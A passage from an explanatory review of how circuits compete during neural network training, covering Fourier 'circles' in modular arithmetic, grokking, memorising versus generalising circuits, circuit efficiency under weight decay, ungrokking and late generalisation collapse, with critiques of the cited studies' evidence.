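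In the equations of He and colleagues, each frequency within a neuron grows just as fast as it would without the others. They describe the frequencies as competing, but this does not meet the definition of competition used here.

The choice of activation seems to affect how unevenly competing neurons grow. Training with squared activations was unstable, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. Neurons in ReLU networks grew more evenly. We would expect this difference from the growth law, because a ReLU neuron's strength is a product of two factors instead of three.

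### Which circles survive in the whole network

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* tracks the circles across a whole network. With p = 59, there were 29 circles. The network represented each number by 128 trainable values, called its embedding, and passed the embeddings of both numbers to two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Each circle's signal is the squared size of its frequency's component in a Fourier transform of the embeddings. All 29 signals were roughly similar at the start. By the end of training, three to five circles had strong signals and the others had almost vanished.

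To test whether the initial signal mattered, the researchers made ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training examples. A circle's initial signal correlated strongly (0.85) with the share of runs in which it survived, but a circle with a large initial signal could still disappear in a given run.

A second experiment changed one circle's initial signal and left the rest of the embedding unchanged. The circle survived in nearly every run when its signal was far above the average of the others, and rarely when it was far below. This is good evidence that a stronger initial signal causes a circle to survive. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the researchers recorded only whether the altered circle survived, not how its advantage affected the others.

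They then built embeddings with two sizeable circles and reduced the remaining signals almost to zero. The larger circle always survived. The smaller survived more often the closer it was in size to the larger, but the network sometimes revived one of the near-absent circles instead. Multiplicative growth may allow this revival, because a circle's strength depends on later layers as well as on the embedding. Nonzero weights in those layers can pass gradient back to an embedding component that is zero.

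Circles whose signals held up best over the first four training steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that used the initial signal and the change at step four separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of the 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle will disappear would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The paper does not mention balancing the two groups or testing the classifier on separate runs.

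More circles survived as the researchers widened the embedding from 16 to 128 values per number. In the paper's ecosystem analogy, the embedding's width is the supply of resources. More circles also survived when p was larger, although there were then more to begin with. A wider embedding may also help because, once it has at least as many values per number as there are numbers, even a random embedding contains a perfect circle of every frequency, if later layers combine the values suitably. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their random values and trained only the later layers, the network did much better on new examples above this width than below it.

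The surviving circles also worked together. When the researchers removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could no longer do the task. With two left, the loss was still high, and with three it was nearly zero. But a network learned the task with only two circles, and faster than the original, when its initial embedding contained just the two that had become strongest in an earlier run. When it started with two random circles instead, at least three survived.

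He and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety. They built solutions from 128 neurons with weights of a fixed size, and the loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and almost zero with all 11. Each neuron adds an error that depends on its frequency and phase, and the errors cancel when the neurons are varied enough. Their trained network also kept every frequency, each in its own group of neurons. Its neurons received the numbers directly, whereas the circles in the other study shared one embedding under strong weight decay. Without weight decay, all the circles in that study survived too, but the network failed on new examples.

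To describe how the circles affected one another, the researchers began with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for a prey population x and a predator population y:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The product xy means that the two species affect each other only if both are present. Equations of this kind, with circle signals in place of populations, fitted the training curves closely but had far too many adjustable coefficients. For 29 circles there are 435 products. When the researchers used the fitted equations to compute a whole training run, errors accumulated until the calculation broke down. Removing the products gave a simpler model:

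dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij · x_j + b_i

Here x_i is the signal of circle i, and b_i is a constant. When circle j is strong, circle i grows more slowly if a_ij is negative and faster if it is positive. The fitted models contained both negative and positive coefficients, and a version with most coefficients set to zero still reproduced the curves reasonably well.

The simpler model weakens the comparison with ecology. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, an extinct species stays extinct, whereas in the linear model a circle can grow from nothing, as some did in the two-circle experiment. The coefficients also only summarize how the signals changed during the first 1,000 steps. The researchers did not change one circle to see whether another responded as the equations predicted, so a negative coefficient is only weak evidence of competition.

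### How far an early lead predicts the outcome

In these accounts, growth depends on current strength, so differences in the random starting weights can have lasting effects. For Pinson and for He and colleagues, alignment with the task matters as well as size. He and colleagues also mention *Alternating gradient flows* (2025), in which Kunin and colleagues describe the emergence of Fourier features as a trade-off between maximising a utility function over dormant neurons and minimising a cost function over active ones. This seems close to Pinson's distinction between the periods before and after neurons reduce the error.

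The accounts differ on when circuits begin to affect one another. In Shi and colleagues' equations, every pathway learns from the same remaining error throughout training. In Pinson's account, this dependence becomes important only when the loss starts to fall, and He and colleagues' equations cover only the period before that. An early lead can therefore arise without competition, and competition then makes the lead hard to reverse.

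Smaller starting weights generally make the result more lopsided, because the circuits have further to grow before the error falls. In the three-layer example, circuits that started at 0.2 and 0.1 would reach 1 and 0.33, while circuits that started at 0.002 and 0.001 would reach 1 and 0.035. This fits Pinson's finding that exponential growth was clearest in the network with the smallest starting weights.

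Pinson gives two reasons why a measurement early in training cannot identify every eventual winner. First, neurons that respond to fewer or fainter examples learn later, so a neuron that looks weak may belong to a group that has hardly started competing. Second, the target directions can change. At first they depend mainly on the average example in each class, but once the loss starts to fall, finer statistical patterns matter more and the set of examples that activates each neuron changes. A neuron badly placed for the first target may be well placed for the next, and can sometimes catch up even though the gradient signal is weaker by then.

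## What does grokking show about memorising and generalising circuits?

In the competitions described so far, the circuit that leads early usually stays ahead. Grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become perfect, looks like the opposite, because the generalising circuit overtakes a memorising circuit that was well ahead. Researchers know in detail how some trained networks that grokked compute their answers, so they can look for traces of the generalising circuit earlier in training, but the memorising circuit is much harder to identify.

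### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to complete arithmetic tables. In their best-known example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4, and the network could learn about a number only from the equations containing it.

Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half of the table barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to 1,000,000 to reach the same level. The loss on that half rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it fell, so for most of that time the network was becoming more confident in wrong answers.

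Power and colleagues left weight decay out of this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. On a different table, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other changes to training. The delay also depended strongly on the size of the training set. When they trained on 25% to 30% of that table, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%.

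### Adding numbers by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned by the end of such a run. Their main example was a one-layer transformer trained to do addition modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Like the networks in the previous section, it placed the numbers around circles and added their angles.

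For a circle of frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. The embedding turns a into the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these coordinates together to find the position of the sum:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

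3. The output weights rotate this position back by each possible answer c, which gives the score cos(w(a+b−c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.
4. The network adds up the scores from all the circles it uses.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. On the circle of frequency 1, each number is 51.4° further round than the last. The number 5 therefore has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas in step 2 give (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, which is the position of 2. The scores for all seven answers are:

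| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One circle is enough to pick out the right answer here, but the next-best answers score almost as high. With a modulus of 113, the gap is much smaller. On the circle of frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 on the circle of frequency 35, so using both circles removes the ambiguity.

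The network in the main example used five of 56 possible frequencies. A sum of five cosine terms, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except those frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Together with patterns in the weights, these interventions are strong evidence about the finished network. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each.

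### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to look back through training. They computed two measures from saved copies of the network:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the rotation algorithm improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are missing. If it is low, the network can fit those examples without the rotation algorithm.

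Excluded loss relies on the assumption that a memorising circuit spreads its output over many frequencies, so that removing five of them barely affects it. Together, the two measures divided the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
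| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Continues to fall |

Each epoch, or pass through the training set, was a single weight update in this experiment, so the generalising circuit developed over thousands of updates while test loss hardly changed. The sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation and then dropped sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay contributed to both phases. In a run without weight decay, the network never generalised and excluded loss did not rise.

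A network can contain a working generalising circuit and still get unseen pairs wrong, because it adds the scores from both circuits. Suppose that on an unseen pair the rotation algorithm scores the correct answer 3 points above every other answer, while the leftover memorising weights add 5 points to one of the 112 wrong answers. The network then gives that wrong answer. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the main run, the network's answers became more accurate well before the full network's did. The full network's test accuracy jumped once the scores from the memorising weights had shrunk.

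*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same order of events in networks that learned other group operations, which are rules, like modular addition, for combining two elements. Test performance improved during cleanup, after restricted loss had begun to fall.

Both measures depend on hindsight. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues describe a version of excluded loss that avoids this by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest resulting loss. It gave broadly similar curves, but Nanda and colleagues still had no way to predict when a network would grok.

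### A few neurons take over

The rotation algorithm was spread across most of the network's neurons. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied a task that a network can solve with only a handful of neurons. Each input was a string of 40 entries, each either +1 or −1. The correct label was the product of three entries, whose positions were the same for every input but were not given to the network. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples with hinge loss and weight decay.

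To find out which neurons were producing the answers, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons from the network, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. They looked for the smallest group that still gave the same answers as the full network, and called it the active subnetwork. This subnetwork was large before grokking and shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. By the end of training, it contained six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

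Those sizes match two known hand-built solutions, one with a neuron for each of the eight possible combinations of the three entries and one with only six neurons. Merrill and colleagues therefore speculate that their networks had learned some version of these solutions. None of the networks learned the four-neuron solution that also exists.

They then traced the final group back through training. Until shortly before test accuracy jumped, its neurons had about the same average norm as the rest. Their norm then grew rapidly while most other neurons shrank towards zero. The neurons that had been most prominent when the network first fitted the training set grew slightly at first and then faded.

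Some of this contrast follows from the method. Merrill and colleagues chose the final group by keeping the neurons with the largest incoming weights, so those neurons were bound to have grown more than the others. The timing and the small size of the group are more informative, because the selection rule did not guarantee either.

Merrill and colleagues base their case for competition on two findings. The small group of neurons grew while the others shrank, and the rest of the network became worse at predicting the answers after grokking. The small group could have caused the others to shrink by bringing every training example to a margin of 1, where the hinge loss gives no gradient to counter weight decay. But Merrill and colleagues did not freeze or slow the small group to see whether the other neurons would then have kept their size.

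They also doubt that the early network only memorises. They trained a transformer like that of Power and colleagues on addition and division. Before grokking, accuracy on unseen examples was near zero for division but well above chance for addition. Accuracy on addition matched the share of unseen sums that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. A network that has memorised 5 + 4 and can also answer 4 + 5 has already learned a general fact about addition, that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

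### The memorising circuit as a remainder

Varma and colleagues measured the two circuits in modular addition more directly, by splitting the logits into two parts. The generalising part is whatever matches the rotation algorithm's cosine waves at any of the 56 frequencies. They defined the memorising part as the remainder because they did not know what algorithm the network used to memorise, and they assumed that no third kind of circuit mattered.

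*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses a similar split for a task whose correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid. It removes the checkerboard pattern from the output and measures memorisation by the training loss of what remains.

Varma and colleagues list several flaws in their measure. On training examples, both circuits give the correct answer a high logit, so the cosine waves can pick up part of the memorising circuit's output. The measure therefore tends to overestimate generalisation and underestimate memorisation. It also uses only the correct answer's logit, although the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others.

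The first flaw can be large. Imagine a pure lookup table that gives the correct answer a score of 1 on every training pair and leaves all other scores at 0. If the training set contains a fraction f of all pairs, the part of the table's output that matches the cosine waves gives the correct answer a score of

f · (1 − 1/p)

on every pair, including the unseen ones. With f = 0.3 and p = 113, this is 0.30. The measure would find a generalising circuit in a network that had only memorised. On unseen pairs it would also assign the memorising circuit a score of −0.30, since the two parts must add up to zero there.

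Excluded loss is much less vulnerable to this problem because it removes only a few frequencies. Removing five frequencies from the same table would lower the correct answer's score on training pairs by less than 0.03. This supports Nanda and colleagues' assumption if memorisation resembles a lookup table.

With these flaws in mind, Varma and colleagues followed one of their training runs. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200. Over the next 1,300 steps, the correct answer's logit rose in both the memorising and generalising parts, although the overall parameter norm was falling. The generalising part's logit then became the larger of the two, but test loss did not start to fall until about step 3,500. By step 4,000, the memorising part's logit was close to zero.

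This agrees with Nanda and colleagues that generalisation develops before test performance improves. Both parts grew for a time, which does not fit a simple exchange in which one circuit grows only as the other shrinks. Test loss kept falling after the reading came near zero. Varma and colleagues attribute this to the removal of wrong scores that the memorising circuit was still producing on unseen pairs, so a reading near zero does not mean that memorisation had disappeared.

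### Separate neurons or shared ones

A memorising circuit would be easier to identify if it gave different answers from the generalising circuit on the training set. To create this difference, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of all sums modulo 97 and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Arithmetic doesn't predict the random answers, so the network could fit them only by memorising them.

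Without weight decay or any similar constraint, the network reproduced nearly all the corrupted answers and also answered nearly all the unseen sums correctly. Its neurons fell into two groups. The weights in one group followed a regular wave, as the rotation algorithm requires, and those in the other did not.

Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least regular ones, the network gradually stopped reproducing the corrupted answers but still got the unseen sums right. Starting with the most regular ones lowered accuracy on unseen sums, while the network still reproduced the corrupted answers. This is the clearest evidence that the two mechanisms can occupy separate neurons.

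Removing the regular neurons also lowered accuracy on the uncorrupted training sums, so the irregular neurons had evidently not stored those answers well enough to produce them alone. In ordinary grokking, every training answer follows the rule, so the memorising circuit must at first fit the same examples that the generalising circuit later handles. The experiment therefore may not show how the weights are divided in ordinary grokking.

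Corrupting some of the training answers also makes cleanup visible in training accuracy. In ordinary grokking, training accuracy stays at 100% during cleanup, since either circuit can produce the answers. With corrupted data and strong enough weight decay, the network first reached high accuracy on both training and test sums. Training accuracy then dropped suddenly to about 65%, the share of answers that had not been corrupted, because the network now gave the true sums on the corrupted examples. By the end, almost all of its neurons had regular weights.

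With batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the activity of each neuron, the irregular neurons instead remained, but the network reduced their influence on the output. A network can therefore stop giving memorised answers while keeping the neurons that stored them.

Doshi and colleagues describe weight decay as converting memorising neurons into generalising ones. Their main evidence is a comparison of the mix of neurons in finished networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. This comparison cannot show whether individual neurons changed roles or some faded while others took over. Merrill and colleagues followed individual neurons and saw the second pattern, but in a different task.

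He et al. suggest that the two mechanisms may share weights from the beginning. In their account of modular addition, the network memorises through a "perturbed" version of the same process by which one frequency comes to dominate each neuron. Weight decay then removes the remaining noise and refines the waves. If so, excluded loss would be harder to interpret, because removing the key frequencies would also remove part of what the network used to memorise.

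### Delayed generalisation without rival circuits

The training curve by itself is weak evidence for two circuits. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the delay before generalisation by the overall size of the weights, measured by their norm. Training loss is high at very small norms and low at all larger ones, so its curve against the norm is L-shaped. The curve for test loss is more like a U, lowest at intermediate norms. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training set quickly but generalise only after its norm has slowly fallen into the intermediate range.

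Guided by this account, Liu and colleagues produced grokking in image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. However, the explanation is compatible with competing circuits. Parameter norm describes the whole network, so it could fall as one circuit replaces another or as a single solution gradually changes.

Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new values from their similarity to known ones. Linear regression has no hidden layers in which a memorising algorithm and a rotation algorithm could form, so this result counts against inferring two distinct algorithms from a delayed rise in accuracy. It does not rule out competition between simpler parts of a model, because the weights in linear regression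 can still compete for gradient signal, as the two-weight example showed.

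## Does the more efficient circuit win?

In grokking, a generalising circuit replaces a memorising circuit that already answers every training example correctly. Varma and colleagues explain this through circuit efficiency. Memorising can bring the cross-entropy close to zero, but the full loss also includes the weight-decay penalty. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces the same logits with smaller weights, the loss can keep falling as that circuit grows and the memorising one shrinks.

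### Three ingredients for grokking

The explanation requires that the task allow both a generalising circuit and a memorising circuit that fit the training data, that the generalising circuit be more efficient, and that it form more slowly. To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of circuits. The generalising table gives the correct answer a score of 1 on every input. The memorising table does the same on training inputs but gives the score of 1 to a wrong answer on test inputs. Training changes only the strength of each table, w_G for the generalising table and w_M for the memorising one.

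Each strength is the product of two factors, as in the two-layer circuits described earlier, so a table with small factors grows slowly. For both tables, one factor started at zero. The other started at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising one.

With all three ingredients present, the memorising table grew first. The generalising table did not grow noticeably until around step 2,500. It then took over, and both the test loss and the total parameter norm fell. When the researchers made the generalising table the less efficient of the two, it never grew. When they let both tables grow equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss. The simulation shows that the three ingredients can produce grokking, but it does not explain why the generalising table would grow more slowly or be more efficient, because the researchers set both properties themselves.

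### How weight decay divides the work

To compare circuits, Varma and colleagues scale them all to produce the same average logit and call the parameter norm of each scaled circuit P. The circuit with the lower P is the more efficient. They then need to know how much norm it takes to make a circuit stronger. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases (constants added at each layer), multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit of strength w therefore has a norm of w^(1/κ) · P, and the loss becomes

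L = L_data(Σ w_i · C_i) + (α/2) · Σ (w_i^(1/κ) · P_i)²

where C_i stands for the logits of circuit i and α sets the strength of weight decay. In the simulation, P was 1 for the generalising table and 2 for the memorising one, κ was 1.2, α was 0.005, and there were 113 possible answers. Minimising this loss with those values gives:

| Circuits available | w_G | w_M | Correct answer's logit in training | Total norm |
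|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising only | – | 7.4 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Generalising only | 8.7 | – | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Both | 7.8 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

Each circuit ends up weaker when the other is available, so the two compete, and the less efficient one loses far more. The data loss depends only on the sum w_G + w_M, so for any given sum the penalty alone decides the split. The penalty for making a circuit slightly stronger is proportional to P² · w^(2/κ − 1), and with κ = 1.2 the exponent is 2/3. The best split is the one at which this is equal for both circuits:

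1 · w_G^(2/3) = 4 · w_M^(2/3)

This makes w_G eight times w_M.

The paper's Theorem D.4 extends the result to any number of circuits that produce identical logits on the training set. If κ is below 2, the loss is lowest when each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets everything. For two circuits whose norms differ by a factor of two, as here, the theorem gives:

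| κ | Strength of the efficient circuit relative to the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times |
| 1.2 | 8 times |
| 1.5 | 64 times |
| 1.8 | about 260,000 times |
| 2 or more | The other circuit disappears |

When κ is below 2, each further increase in a circuit's strength adds more to the penalty than the last, so the penalty is lower if the network uses both circuits. When κ is above 2, each increase adds less than the last, so the penalty is lower if the network uses only one.

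As in the two-weight example, the circuits compete through the shared data loss. The generalising circuit leaves the memorising one too little gradient to offset its weight decay, so the memorising circuit shrinks. This is gradient starvation with weight decay added. Without weight decay, the memorising circuit would only grow more slowly. Training is not moving a fixed amount of norm from one circuit to the other, because in the first table adding the generalising circuit cuts the total norm from 10.6 to 5.9 while the logit rises.

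The theorem identifies the lowest point of the loss, which training may not reach. If κ is above 2, the penalty rises so steeply near zero that it would shrink a very weak generalising circuit to zero, however efficient that circuit might become. The formula also assumes that the circuits have separate weights. It describes the experiments only approximately, because they used AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss.

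### Why memorising needs more norm as data grow

Pope (2022) made an earlier argument for the same preference in *Hypothesis*, an informal post on the AI Alignment Forum. He proposed that gradient descent favours general circuits because more training examples reinforce them. He called a circuit general if it gets many training examples right, whether or not it can handle new ones. Only one example reinforces a circuit that stores a single answer, while weight decay and the updates for every other example weaken it.

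In the one-weight example from the first section, with α = 0.1, a single weight that serves every training example settles at a margin of 1.63. If there are 10 examples and each has its own weight, the margins settle at 0.40. They are smaller because the loss is an average over examples, so each weight gets only a tenth of the signal, while weight decay is as strong as before. With 100 examples, the margins settle at 0.05. Holding every margin at 1 requires a norm of 1 with the shared weight and √D with separate weights, where D is the number of examples.

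Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the paper on circuit efficiency, replied to Pope's post. He agreed that each stored answer gets support from only one example but disagreed about how the general circuit arises. Pope thought that small circuits merge step by step into larger ones. Shah thought that most networks do learn this way, which would explain their smooth loss curves, and that grokking is unusual because in modular arithmetic nothing is useful between memorising the table and knowing the rule. The later paper's explanation of the sudden rise in test accuracy relies on the same assumption, that there are no circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency.

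Shah also proposed a test. If the network has already found the right circuit and learns slowly only because the gradients are tiny, raising the learning rate once grokking starts should speed it up. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, found that a tenfold increase shortened the grokking stage of modular addition from about 1,700 steps to 150. But in Pope's run a tenfold increase kept the network from generalising fully, and in Lieberum's runs on modular division a fivefold increase destroyed the progress already made. Shah accepted that his prediction had failed. The experiments were quick, and they tested his explanation of grokking's speed, not the claim that training favours circuits with a smaller norm.

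### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that a memorising circuit should become less efficient as the training set grows, because the network must add weights to store each new answer, which increases its norm. A generalising circuit should stay equally efficient, because it already answers the new examples correctly and does not have to change.

With only a few examples, memorising should be more efficient, because even a simple general rule takes some norm to compute. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. In the example with separate weights, if the general rule needed a norm of 5 to produce a margin of 1, the critical size would be 25, since √25 = 5. Under the theorem with κ = 1, the generalising circuit would then be four times as strong as the memorising one at 100 examples.

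The strength of weight decay, α, should not affect the critical size, because it multiplies both circuits' penalties equally. It may affect how long training takes. The theory therefore differs from the looser idea that more weight decay means more generalisation.

### Testing the predictions

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions with one-layer transformers, mainly on addition modulo 113.

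To test the first prediction, which concerned efficiency, the researchers measured memorisation and generalisation separately. For memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule could predict. For generalisation, they used large training sets and checked that the rotation algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random starting weights. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce a given logit, while generalising networks did not.

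Efficiency also varied widely with the starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Training on random answers probably makes memorisation look less efficient than it is in ordinary training. A network that memorises real sums can store one answer for both 5 + 4 and 4 + 5, but with random answers it has to store two. This would affect the estimate of the critical size more than the trend.

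Varma and colleagues also tested two predictions about what they call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until the networks generalised, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was below the critical size, memorising should become the more efficient option and test accuracy should fall. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but accuracy on the removed sums dropped from near-perfect to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. Curves for different amounts of weight decay almost coincided, as the theory had also predicted. In nine further tasks, accuracy often fell too, and in most of them the subset size at which it fell did not depend on weight decay.

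Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the theory. The researchers only removed training examples, and the generalising circuit still gave the right answer on all those that remained, so this was not the usual forgetting that happens when a network trains on a new task. The circuit had already formed, so its slow formation cannot explain the result either. The experiment also comes close to the intervention that the definition of competition requires, because removing data made memorising more efficient and the generalising circuit then lost control of the output.

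A network's answer changes as soon as one score overtakes another, even if both change gradually, so the sharp fall in accuracy does not mean that one circuit suddenly replaced the other. In the same runs, the ratio of the generalising part's logit to the memorising part's rose steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. This looks more like the case where κ is below 2 and both circuits survive, although the ratio depends on the imperfect split of the logits described in the previous section.

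The last prediction was semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy near the critical size. The theory allows this but does not require it, since training near that size might instead produce a network that relies on only one circuit. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size, hoping that random variation would leave the two circuits evenly matched in some runs. At least six runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one at 83% test accuracy.

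Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The parameter norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 100%. They suspect that training had produced a more efficient generalising circuit. If so, generalising circuits also compete with one another, and an account with only two competing circuits is incomplete.

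### The starting point matters

The outcome depends on a network's history as well as on the efficiency of its circuits. One of the semi-grokking runs reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had already grokked kept about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

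They also found that, on small datasets, networks that started from a grokked solution ended with lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The randomly started networks therefore did not reach a better solution that existed, at least within the training time allowed. This limits the theorem, which takes the available circuits as given, because a more efficient circuit cannot win if training never finds it.

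### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay is essential to this explanation, yet Power and colleagues had observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their account and accept that the account is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has some other effect that also favours generalising circuits, and that this effect and weight decay together determine the speed of grokking. That would explain why grokking usually takes longer with less weight decay but can still happen without it.

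The suggestion has some theoretical support. Varma and colleagues cite a proof by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li that gradient descent, in a broad class of networks, moves towards solutions with a large margin relative to their norm. This is close to favouring efficient solutions, and it does not require the norm to fall. A network can become more efficient while its weights grow, as long as its logits grow faster than the larger weights alone would explain. Varma and colleagues did not test whether this effect is strong enough to cause grokking in practice.

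A rising norm is therefore weaker evidence against efficiency than it may seem. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) claim in *When Data Falls Short* that their experiments refute explanations based on weight decay or falling norms. They trained a transformer on addition or subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked, then trained a second network on the same operation modulo 107, partly using the first network's output probabilities (knowledge distillation). The second network generalised from only 20% of the possible pairs, even without weight decay, and its norm rose throughout. Without distillation, networks trained on that much data did not generalise within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay.

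This shows that a network can generalise without weight decay or a falling norm, but not that the network generalised below the critical size in Varma and colleagues' sense. Singh and colleagues put the threshold at 25% of the data because networks with that much or less did not grok in their experiments. But 20% of the pairs modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, which is more than in any of the 200 semi-grokking runs. Some of those runs generalised after millions of epochs, so the networks without a teacher might also have generalised with more training.

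Distillation also changes the competition. The teacher has already learned a general solution, and its outputs contain information about every possible answer to an example. That could help a generalising circuit to form and make memorising less efficient by giving the network more to store. Weight decay still seems to have helped when there was no teacher. With 30% of the pairs, only networks with weight decay grokked within 15,000 iterations.

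### When generalisation collapses later

In ungrokking, generalisation is lost after the researcher removes data. Prakash and Martin (2026) report in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* that it can also be lost when the dataset stays the same. They trained a small network without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for up to 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and later fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. In a transformer trained on modular addition, average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. Both final accuracies are well above what guessing would give, which is 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the sums, although the paper describes the decline as a return to chance.

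Efficiency does not explain this collapse, since the two circuits' relative efficiency had not changed. However, Varma and colleagues' theory does not strictly cover the digit network, because that network was trained without weight decay and with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Adding a little weight decay reduced the collapse to a slight decline. The paper does not give the transformer's weight decay.

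Measurements inside the transformer suggest that the generalising circuit kept producing a signal after the collapse, but that other parts of the network drowned it out or distorted it. The collapse therefore does not seem to have been ungrokking with a different cause. The same three circles dominated the transformer's average logits before and after the collapse, and their contribution was about seven times as large afterwards. The embedding, however, had spread over many other frequencies.

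*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) poses a more direct problem for the theory, because the collapse occurred in networks with weight decay. Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 epochs on half of all sums modulo 97, about 4,700 examples. A dataset this large should strongly favour the generalising circuit. Of the five networks trained at each level of weight decay, all kept generalising at 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1.0 and four at 2.0. With so few runs, it is unclear how the amount of weight decay affects the outcome. Some networks also recovered from a drop in accuracy, so a temporary instability in training could explain part of the result.

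Prakash and Martin propose an explanation based on the statistics of each layer's weights. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and compare the result with what random matrix theory predicts. If one direction in the shuffled matrix is still far stronger than expected, which they call a correlation trap, a few extremely large weights must be responsible. They found no traps in either task before the collapse but several afterwards. In the digit network, some of the affected weights had formed templates of particular digits.

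Correlation traps may help detect the collapse, but the evidence that they cause it is weak. Prakash and Martin did not test whether removing the large weights would restore accuracy. Their second measure, an exponent that describes how a layer's strength is spread across directions, is supposed to be close to 2 when a network generalises best. After the collapse, it was well below 2 in the digit network but rose to 3.9 in the transformer. Verma found that the exponent fell below 2 as grokking began and stayed there, so it gave no separate sign of the later collapse.

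### What sets the delay

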